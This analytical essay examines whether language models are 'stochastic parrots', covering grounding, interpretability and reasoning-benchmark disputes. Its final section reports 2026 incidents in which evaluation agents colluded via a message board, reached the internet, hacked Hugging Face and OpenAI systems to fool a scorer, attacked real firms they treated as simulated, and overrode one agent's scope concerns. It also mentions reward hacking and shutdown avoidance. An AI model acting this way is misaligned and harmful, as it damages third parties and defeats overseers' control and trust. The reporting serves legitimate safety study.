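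In 2026 Bender conceded that models trained on images together with text may meet her definition of meaning, though only in a very thin way. The meaning is presumably thin because a caption pairs the word "dog" with a pattern of pixels but gives little information about why anyone would mention the dog.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think images are neither necessary nor sufficient. To a computer, a photograph is another array of numbers, and a model could learn patterns in the pixels without representing anything beyond them. In a blog post that accompanied the final version of their paper in 2026, they were more interested in robots whose training combines seeing, acting and succeeding. They also repeated that a system can have states that are about the world without having a mind or understanding language. One reader replied that a thermometer tracks temperature and understands nothing. Coelho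 Mollo and Millière would agree that it understands nothing, so the comparison does not refute them, but it shows how modest their conclusion is.

### Can a learner reconstruct the missing side?

Bender and Koller discuss a loophole in their Java example. Public code contains tests that state what a program should produce, and a learner might use these to work out what the code does. Bender and Koller reply that a developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise tests, and that this amounts to partial grounding.

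Merrill, Yoav Goldberg (who also criticised the parrots paper) and colleagues (2021) analysed the loophole mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagined a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets a correct answer, which is much more help than real text gives. The learner must then represent each expression in a way that makes it possible to tell, in every context, whether two expressions are equal.

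The learner can succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as 2 + 6 does in arithmetic. For a given expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each equals the expression, and records the position of the first match. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value.

In most programming languages, though, a variable can hold 2 in one place and 6 in another, and for such languages Merrill and colleagues proved that the learner can fail. They constructed a family of languages, each with a hidden number m that may be infinite, in which a program checks whether some number n is smaller than m. Suppose the learner asks about several values of n, the largest being N, and the answer is always "true". Then m could be infinite, or it could be N + 1. These two languages give different answers from n =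 N + 1 onwards, but the learner can't tell them apart from the answers it has. The same problem arises after any finite number of questions.

The result is less damaging to language models than it sounds. A person limited to the same questions couldn't solve the problem either. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find m quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues also allow no errors, a standard that human speakers don't meet. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they suspect a similar limit applies there.

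The favourable result is also limited, because it is possible to know that two expressions have the same value without knowing what that value is. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is a matter of identifying objects in the world, a system without grounding does not have it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colour words and asked for the codes of others. The model did well, apparently because it had learned from text how colours are arranged relative to one another and needed only a few examples to match that arrangement to the codes. So the premise that form alone leaves something undetermined is probably right, but the missing part may be small.

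Bender and Koller also described a result that they said would seem to contradict their conclusion. A program would have to learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without seeing any translations, and do as well as programs that had seen them. But they added that this might only show that translation does not require understanding, and if that reply is allowed, no success at translation could refute them.

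### Reference without learning

A language model's words may refer to things even if the model never learns what those things are. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a logic student named Luke texts the same words. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the theorem, but the ants have said nothing.

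According to the philosophical view called externalism, what a word refers to depends on more than the speaker's beliefs. Someone might have read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's work. If beliefs alone determined reference, that person's use of "Peano" would refer to Gödel. It refers to Peano because the person got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to him. Similarly, someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech. A model's training text is also more than bare form, because its words come with a history of people using them to refer to things.

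Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. Young children seem to meet that condition and ants do not. To make membership look plausible for a model, they imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. One day he writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy's words refer to things outside. But a sceptic can say that the example is persuasive because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out.

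The argument does not refute Bender and Koller's conclusion, since they were writing about what a model learns, as Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge. It does weaken the stronger claim that a model's output is meaningless until a reader interprets it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates linguistic meaning, which an expression has in the language, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends by using it. A chatbot's sentence about Peano could have linguistic meaning, and be false, even if nobody meant anything by it. Inheriting reference requires little, however, since a photocopy of Luke's message is also about Peano even though the photocopier understands nothing.

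### Fluent text and the mind behind it

The parrots paper warns that readers tend to imagine a mind behind fluent text, and this warning does not depend on Bender's theory of meaning. A makes this mistake in the octopus story, and people formed attachments to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, even when they knew it was a program. Bender told Weil that we have built machines that can "mindlessly generate text" but "haven't learned how to stop imagining the mind behind it".

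Fluent writing is weaker evidence of intelligence in a system trained only to imitate fluent text than in a person. Readers may infer that such a system is intelligent because people who write well usually are. The strength of the evidence depends on the probability of fluent text if the writer is intelligent, divided by its probability if the writer is not. This ratio is large for a stranger's letter but close to 1 for the system. If the system's two probabilities were, for illustration, 99% and 95%, someone who began at even odds that it was intelligent should move to about 51%.

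A model's fluency is poor evidence that it is intelligent, but it may still be intelligent. Similarly, a white coat in a costume shop is poor evidence that the wearer is a doctor, though some of the customers may be doctors. Pointing out that fluency proves nothing removes one reason to think a model is intelligent without giving a reason to think it is unintelligent.

Deciding the question requires other evidence, some of it much stronger than fluency. Good prose does not make a mathematical proof valid, so a talent for sounding right cannot explain the olympiad medals of 2025. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro describes critics who make the opposite error to A's and treat successful performance as no evidence at all. They define real intelligence so that a machine cannot qualify, then dismiss whatever it does as imitation. Gilestro likens this to Thomas Jefferson's dismissal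 of the enslaved poet Phillis Wheatley, but insists that the two cases are morally incommensurable. The comparison shows how refusing to count evidence can protect a prejudice, but it cannot show that language models are intelligent.

Gilestro also discusses a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a stored table. The table would have to be larger than the observable universe, so a real system that passes a demanding test cannot be relying on memorisation alone. It may still be using shortcuts, as models did on some of the tests that Bender and Koller discuss. Bender and Koller avoided Gilestro's trap in 2020 because they predicted a failure that anyone could look for. A critic who keeps the same conclusion after the prediction fails, and offers no new argument, comes much closer to that trap.

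### What depends on the word "understanding"

In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues had found no definitive reason to think that such models could never understand language.

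Some of this disagreement is probably about what "understanding" means. If it means recovering what a speaker intended, and text alone gives no access to intentions, then a text-only model does not understand, and a chatbot with images and human feedback may understand a little. If it means having concepts that are related in the right ways, the text-only model already understands in part. Gilestro, who writes about intelligence, defines it as the ability to reach goals flexibly in new situations, and under a definition like that, performance can settle the question. For Cojocariu, grounding comes from a living creature's encounters with the world, and no test conducted in words could reveal it. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it understands, and another benchmark will not resolve that disagreement.

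Other conclusions hold however one defines "meaning". Readers attribute intentions to text that may have none behind it. Fluency is weak evidence of intelligence in a system built to be fluent. Further training on checked answers gives a model information that predicting text does not. A could test a model's instructions for a coconut catapult by building one.

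## What "stochastic parrot" can mean, and the evidence

People who call language models stochastic parrots may be making any of several claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others. David Manheim's blog post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) distinguishes seven. Its title refers to how people keep repeating versions that have been refuted.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it | Manheim's verdict |
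|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | The model's behaviour is nothing but statistics, taken from its training data, about which piece of text follows which | Good predictions in contexts unlike any it met in training | Dead |
| Brittle pattern-matching | Its competence is a surface pattern left by training and will collapse on unfamiliar problems | Steady performance on unfamiliar problems | Ill or dead |
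| Wrong inner process | Its answers may be right, but what happens inside it is not reasoning | Finding the required process inside it, once someone has specified one | Ill or dead |
| No updating of beliefs | Its weights are fixed after training, so it cannot revise a belief | Suitable changes in its answers after new evidence | Dead |
| No goals | It has no ends of its own | Pursuit of an end across situations and around obstacles, without instructions to do so | Ill |
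| No social accountability | Reasoning means answering to others for what one asserts, which a model cannot do | No test of ability; only a change in its social standing | Caged and unkillable |
| Missing ingredient | It lacks a soul, consciousness or something else beyond computation | Nothing, in most versions | Unkillable |

The list omits the claim that models have no connection between words and things, although the 2021 definition comes closest to that one.

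### A Markov chain, but not a table

In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A language model fits this definition if its whole context counts as the present state. The context is the limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model reads, and the model computes all its hidden states from those tokens. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved the equivalence for any model that predicts one token at a time from a limited context, whatever its internal design. Manheim is therefore mathematically wrong to write that language models "are not Markovian" and that even GPT-2 had hidden states which no Markov process could describe.

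Zekri and colleagues give the example of a tiny model that knows two symbols, 0 and 1, and reads at most three of them at a time. It has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts, so its entire behaviour fits in a table with 14 rows. A model with 50,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions has 50,000^1,000 full-length contexts, or roughly 10^4,699. For GPT-3, they compare 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text with about 10^9,632 possible transitions.

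Most of those contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of sensible ones as T × b^(K−1), where T is the number of tokens, K the number of positions and b the number of tokens that can reasonably come next. The example still has about 10^1,004 sensible contexts if b is 10, and about 10^305 if b is only 2. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, so no collection of text could fill such a table.

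Older language models avoided the problem by using only the last few words. An n-gram model counts how often each word follows the previous two or three, so it needs a table only for those short strings. Manheim's description of the Markov claim fits n-gram models well. But we learn almost nothing about how a system works from the fact that it is a Markov chain, including whether it tabulates or generalises, which is the important difference. A chess program with a fixed memory and a random-number generator is a Markov chain too.

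Two older experiments tested this on a small scale. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from randomly played games of Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. Its top-ranked next move was illegal about once in 10,000 times. They then retrained it without any game that began with one opening move, which removed nearly a quarter of all possible games, and its moves were still almost always legal in the games left out. A lookup table of the training games would have had no entries for those games. The researchers could also read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so its predictions depended on that representation.

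In 2023 Charles Jin and Martin Rinard ran a similar test on programs that steer a robot around a grid, written in a teaching language called Karel. They trained a model only to predict the next token. As the model got better at writing correct programs, a simple classifier could more accurately read from its internal activity where the robot would be partway through a program, which the training text never stated. To check that the classifier was not computing the position itself, they swapped the meanings of some commands and trained new classifiers to match, and these did worse.

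Both results are strong evidence against the lookup table. The Karel result is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, because each training program came with examples of the robot's starting and final positions, while their Java example deliberately left out inputs and outputs. Othello and Karel are also small, orderly worlds, and a network that can represent 64 squares may still represent medicine or law only patchily.

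### What "next-token predictor" describes

Many people state the parrot claim as "it only predicts the next word". In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper objects that this describes only pretraining. To show the difference, Piper asked a base version of GPT-2 who was president in 1880. It continued the question as if it were part of a history book and invented a president who had resigned under fire. When asked to answer in iambic pentameter, it again just continued the text, with something about a Mrs Taylor's letters. A current chatbot, which has also been through post-training, tries to write the verse.

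One reader replied that models at every stage are next-token predictors, and that further training merely shifts the predictions. Piper and the reader are both partly right. A finished chatbot still gives a probability for every possible next token, and software still picks one. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities reflect which continuations earned high scores, rather than estimating what would come next on a web page. "Predictor" therefore describes the form of the output but not the training target. Piper goes too far in crediting almost all of the intelligent behaviour to the later stages, which would achieve very little with a network that had not been pretrained.

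The writer Scott Alexander thinks the objection fails even for a base model. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he distinguishes what a learning process rewards from what the resulting system does. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but a person working on a sum is not thinking about sex, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction. Similarly, training for prediction may produce machinery that does arithmetic, if doing arithmetic is the best way to predict the answer.

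Alexander cites a study in which Anthropic examined how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks the number of characters already in the line using a curve in a six-dimensional space, and in effect rotates such curves to compare that count with the line's width. It is predicting the next token by measuring the line. Alexander also argues that the human brain learns largely by predicting its next sensation. That theory is more contested, but his main point doesn't depend on it. Researchers can't infer from the training target whether a model has learned a sound method or a superficial trick, so they have to examine the model itself.

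### Looking for the inner process

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used what they called attribution graphs to study how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces its answers. They replaced parts of the model with a stand-in whose components were easier to interpret, and traced which components influenced which. They then checked the result by suppressing or swapping components in the original model.

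Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated components for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas components with those for California, it answered Sacramento. So it had combined two facts and was not just recalling a sentence that linked Dallas to Austin. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it activated candidates for the final word, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line, and then wrote the line to end with one of them.

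To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to find the last digit, then combined them into 95. When asked how it got the answer, it gave the method children learn at school, carrying the one. The model had done real arithmetic, but not in the way it described. This mismatch matters for research that treats a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer.

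The graphs gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic was studying its own product. The graphs are good evidence that something like intermediate reasoning sometimes happens, but much weaker evidence about how often.

Whether they refute the claim that models use the wrong inner process depends on what the right process is. Gary Marcus gives a definite answer. According to Manheim, he accepts that models have rich internal representations but thinks they are the wrong kind, because reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols, with variables and rules that apply to whatever fills them. This claim about the models' inner workings predicts that they will fail on new combinations of familiar parts. A critic who won't say what the right process would look like is making the claim in the last row of the table.

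### Shortcuts and "The Illusion of Thinking"

A network has learned a shortcut when it relies on a clue that happened to accompany right answers in its training data. It does well until the clue disappears. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3, warned that more powerful models trained on narrower data have more opportunity to exploit such clues. Test questions can also leak into the training text, in which case a high score may reflect memorization.

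*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested "reasoning" models, which write a chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The team chose puzzles because it suspected that models had already seen older questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. People did better on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The other puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks. Each model made 25 attempts at each difficulty level, and a simulator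 checked every move.

On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions pulled ahead on harder puzzles, but as the difficulty rose further, the accuracy of both fell to near zero. As the reasoning models approached that point, they wrote less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, even though the three-pair version can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have had little practice with them. It therefore looks as if the models depend on familiar examples.

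Alex Lawsen replied to Apple's paper within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and acknowledges that Claude Opus, an AI model, did most of the work. Its most damaging point was that Apple had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that long answers exceed the models' output limit. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks in Tower of Hanoi, and one model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Several models nearly always succeeded when asked instead for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks.

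Most models collapsed before nine disks, when they still had room to write out the solution, so the objection about room doesn't explain their failures. Lawsen concedes this and proposes that models misjudge their limits and stop early, but that doesn't explain illegal moves. The program test was small, as Lawsen also admits, and a model could have learned the program from the many textbooks that print it.

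In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing puzzles above five pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. They pointed out that with eight disks the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any output limit. They also set one model to always choose its most probable token, which removes random slips, and its accuracy still collapsed. They refused to let models use programs, which they compared to a student bringing software to an exam on integration by hand.

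Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so length was no longer an obstacle, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model could handle 100 pairs with a four-person boat, but it struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. Apple's critics were therefore right about River Crossing but mostly wrong about the Tower of Hanoi.

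### What a sudden collapse shows

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the method to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They again found sharp drops, often of more than 50 percentage points. They reason that a system following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse indicates pattern-matching.

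A sudden drop in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi doesn't show that a model lacks the method. A system that has the correct method but makes a mistake on 1% of its moves would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate can produce a sharp drop in accuracy. Utsho and colleagues themselves give the formula behind this calculation. Such errors would also explain why supplying the method did not help the models Apple tested, since they already had it. They cannot explain failures in River Crossing after four moves, which remain the better evidence of brittleness.

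If models fail because of occasional slips, checking their work should fix the problem. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, with only the information needed for that step. They repeated the question until one answer led by a set number of votes, discarding badly formatted replies. If each reply is right 99% of the time, a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 96 million, even if all the wrong replies agree with one another. But people had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the result shows reliable execution and is only weak evidence about planning.

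Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tried to design a task that models could not solve with shortcuts. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) A model has to recover a hidden formula one term at a time. At each step it receives the terms found so far and some new data, and it must cancel out the known terms' effect on the data to find the next term. The known terms alone give no hint of the next, and the data and its general statistics are of little use without them. The models' accuracy collapsed as the formula grew, sooner in small models than in leading ones, but it did not collapse when the models could write and run code.

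The model had to understand the task well enough to write the right program for a random, unpublished formula, although Apple's exam analogy implies that using code is cheating. People who do long sums on paper are reasoning too. The experiment supports the claim that a model working unaided makes mistakes in long, exact calculations, which is a narrower claim than the parrot charge. Most agents in use in 2026 don't have to work unaided, because they can run code.

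Some evidence points the other way, even when models don't use tools. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini models solved block-stacking problems at sizes where standard planning programs failed. The amount the models wrote grew in proportion to the length of the plan, which fits a method that clears one tower at a time. Part of this evidence comes from the models' own written reasoning, which the addition example gives reason to treat with care.

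### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems are a good test of whether a model merely repeats its training data, because nobody has written down the answers. In 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and a mathematics foundation had offered a million dollars for solving each of them. Koplow and colleagues, who had just measured a collapse, write that such reports suggest reasoning models have some ability to go beyond their training data.

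If a language model correctly solved a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades, that would be strong evidence against the claim that its competence must fail on unfamiliar problems. A critic can reply that the model recombined techniques from published papers. It no doubt did, but mathematicians do this too. If recombining known techniques into such a proof counts as parroting, the word no longer implies any limit on what a language model can do.

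A solved problem is better evidence of what a system can do than of how reliably it can do it, because a company can run many attempts and publish the one that passes a check. A model may produce new mathematics and still lose track of a children's puzzle when it has no tools. Describing a model's brittleness now means specifying which tasks it fails, how often and with what help, as one would when describing an employee's weaknesses.

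### Beliefs and goals

The claim that a model cannot update its beliefs relies on the fact that its weights normally stay fixed once training ends. But a model can also learn from the text it is given, an ability called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 instructions and usually between 10 and 100 worked examples, followed by a new case, without adjusting any weights. It could use an invented word in a sentence after reading a single definition. It also got better at removing stray symbols from words with more examples.

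Manheim contradicts himself about when the evidence appeared. He writes that the ability was known before the parrots paper came out, and then that Bender and her co-authors could not have seen the evidence because it came out afterwards. The GPT-3 paper dates from May 2020, about ten months before the parrots paper came out in March 2021, and it credits earlier work on GPT-2 with the basic approach. Bender and her co-authors discussed GPT-3 at length, so they could have considered this evidence.

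Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. That distinction is hard to draw for people as well. Someone who is told that a meeting has moved to Tuesday changes a belief, whether or not their general knowledge changes. The fair criticism of models is that such a change usually disappears when the conversation ends, unless software saves it. Manheim rightly calls this a contingent engineering limitation.

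He is less consistent about goals. His table lists the claim as "ill", but his text calls it dead if it is meant as an empirical claim. He cites research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on something harmful, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. This shows that a disposition can spread, but a disposition is not quite a goal. Agents that keep working around obstacles to reach an end are better evidence, and the rhyming couplet is a very small example of aiming at something in advance. Anyone who insists that these goals are not the model's own needs to say what would make them so, since a person's goals have causes too.

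### Claims that no experiment can settle

The claim about accountability, hinted at in a footnote in the parrots paper, is based on some philosophers' view that reasoning is a social practice in which people give reasons and answer for them. Manheim calls this the most sophisticated of the seven claims. He replies that it concerns a model's status and not its abilities, and that refusing the status is society's decision. A model could therefore lack the status and still have the abilities.

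The final claim is that models lack something no computation could supply. Manheim says serious critics don't hold it, and that it has nothing to do with being stochastic or a parrot. But he groups consciousness with the soul too quickly. Someone may think consciousness is entirely physical but depends on living tissue, and discoveries about the brain could count for or against that. Still, a view about whether a model feels anything does not predict whether it can plan.

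### How one phrase holds an alliance together

Manheim borrows the term "conflationary alliance" from the researcher Andrew Critch, who first applied it to the word "consciousness". People in such an alliance mean different things by one expression, but they are slow to define it because appearing to agree is useful to them. One person says "stochastic parrot" to mean that the models are simple, another to mean that nobody is accountable for what they produce, and a third to reassure people that the models have no goals. If the models are brittle, the sensible policy is to keep them away from work where mistakes do serious harm, whereas if the problem is accountability, it is to make companies liable, and better models make that more urgent.

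Having several meanings also makes the phrase hard to refute, because when evidence contradicts one, a speaker can switch to another without admitting it. Manheim adds that speakers may not do this deliberately. Bender replies that the phrase was never a hypothesis. She can say this because she has a particular description in mind, but people who use the phrase to predict failure can't give the same reply.

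Gyges argues in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that defenders of the phrase face a dilemma. If it covers only systems trained purely to predict strings of text, it no longer describes the leading models. If it covers today's models, which learn from more than text, its defenders have abandoned their premises.

Other parts of the essay are weaker. Gyges says the argument was obsolete when it appeared because systems that paired pictures with captions already existed, but the argument was about systems that learn from text alone, such as GPT-3. Gyges also cites a 2024 finding that networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images organise concepts more similarly as they grow. That is hard to explain if networks learn nothing about the world from text, although the match was far from complete.

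The essay's political argument may matter most to the phrase's defenders. Gyges shares many of their concerns but thinks the phrase undermines those concerns. Students can hand in machine-written essays because the machine writes passable ones. The Chinese government uses models in minority languages for surveillance, and Gyges sees little chance of preventing such uses elsewhere if critics insist that they cannot work.

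The comparison to parrots is itself a problem, because parrots can do more than mimic. Gyges notes that they make tools and pick five-step locks. Peter Mawhorter, a critic of the AI industry, argues in *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?* (2026) that a parrot answering a question about a cracker knows what a cracker is, and shares enough of its owner's understanding for the two to have a real conversation about food.

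Opponents of the phrase can make a similar mistake when they refute the claim that a model is a lookup table and then say they have refuted every other criticism too. One of Piper's readers, who shared the frustration with the parrot argument, complained about people who treat its failure as proof that superintelligence will arrive within ten years. That forecast needs its own evidence. It helps to ask anyone who uses the phrase, or claims to have refuted it, which of the claims they mean and what result would change their mind.

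## Does a lack of understanding make AI harmless?

Some people go from "language models are only parrots" to "AI can't cause a catastrophe". Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. Language models have no understanding and no goals.
2. Only something with understanding or goals could cause a catastrophe.
3. Therefore language models pose no catastrophic risk.

People argue a lot about whether language models understand anything. They pay much less attention to whether a system needs understanding to cause harm. If it doesn't, the models could be "stochastic parrots" and still cause harm.

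### Harm without a mind

The smallpox virus could not understand or want anything, yet it killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Software can also do damage without understanding anything. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital made a mistake when it installed new trading software, and the program flooded the stock market with unintended orders. The firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

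The virus example refutes the second premise as stated. It doesn't show that language models are dangerous, since most things without understanding are harmless. A defender can also narrow the premise to catastrophes in which AI takes control away from people, and say that these would require purposes, unlike an epidemic.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls an old example of a game-playing agent that was supposed to win a boat race. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to hit the same targets over and over and never finished. Training had strengthened whatever behavior earned points, so the agent acted as if it had a goal other than the one its designers intended, though it presumably did not want points as a person wants money.

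"Goal" has a rich sense, in which having a goal involves caring about something, and a thin sense, in which it only involves adjusting one's behaviour until some outcome is reached. The first premise is most plausible in the rich sense. The second, even when limited to takeover, is plausible only in the thin sense, because a system that can plan its way around obstacles is equally hard to stop whether or not it cares about anything. The argument seems to work because "goal" changes meaning between the premises. "Understanding" is ambiguous in a similar way. To escape human control, a machine would need to predict the effects of its actions, but it might not need to grasp meaning as Bender and Koller define it.

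A better argument for harmlessness is based on what models can do, rather than on whether they understand. If models can't plan reliably or cope with unfamiliar problems, they can't outmanoeuvre people who want to switch them off. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on how capable the models are, which changes from year to year. It also doesn't rule out harm from accidents or misuse.

### Critics who see danger anyway

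The "stochastic parrots" paper itself listed dangers of large language models. Stuart Russell, who had written of "randomized parrots" before it appeared, is one of the best-known people warning that humans could lose control of AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Russell says this danger depends on the machine's competence, not on whether it is conscious.

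Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, later worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where she and several colleagues wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). It argues that the risk to people grows with the control they cede to an agent. This argument doesn't depend on whether the agent understands anything. Mitchell and her colleagues oppose building systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

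Emily Bender and Alex Hanna reject predictions of extinction, so they accept part of the conclusion. But *The AI Con* attributes the danger to people's misplaced trust and to the conduct of the companies that profit from it. Bender restated the case in a 2026 encyclopedia article, arguing that companies exploit readers' habit of imagining a mind behind fluent text to sell software for work that nobody has shown it can do. When an institution then lets the software make decisions, she writes, it becomes harder to hold anyone responsible. She gives four reasons, taken from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum: many people have a hand in any system, software licences disclaim liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and it is easy to blame the computer. The article also quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA and saw the machine's lack of understanding as the reason to worry. In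 1976 he warned against giving computers "tasks that demand wisdom", since nobody knew how to make them wise.

In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Gary Marcus (2026) compares these agents to cars with defective brakes and wants the US government to order a temporary recall.

### What the agents did

The hardest case for the inference that AI is harmless if it lacks understanding is a series of break-ins by AI agents that companies began to disclose in July 2026. The largest started with an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of software in a specified way and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

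Agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, which they also used to reach the internet. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Security monitoring at OpenAI raised an alarm on 19 July, after agents had also got into OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Outside researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. The agents had found a way to work out the hidden codes within hours. But in their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that an automatic scorer would check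 how they had obtained the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer that would help them fool it. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

Some agents refused to join in. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another noted that its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face and paused, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

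The investigation had serious limits. Its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier training runs and everything after 13 July. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the activity. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

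Anthropic reported four smaller incidents, three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and a fourth in September. In all four, the instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured it and left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

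Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the real internet as simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September after testing it. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record with added evidence that the systems were real, and it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies shown the same outputs without the history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and called its behaviour reckless. The company was judging its own product, though it has given METR access for an independent investigation.

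### No intent, so no problem?

After the Hugging Face attack, some people did argue, or came close to arguing, that AI is harmless because it doesn't understand anything. The columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collected their replies to him in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. One Bluesky user called it a category error to see intent in a statistical process and wrote that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." Another wrote that the system was "not sentient" and had learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton takes the first user to mean that there is nothing to worry about, although the user doesn't quite say that in the part Newton quotes.

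If the first user is right that the system had no intentions of its own, the only intent involved was in the prompt, which told each agent to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The break-in went against that intent, so a system without intentions still attacked a company. The second reply explains where the behaviour might have come from. But as Newton points out, a model that acts out the science fiction in its training data is more worrying for that reason, and whether the intruder is sentient makes little difference to the owner of a hacked server.

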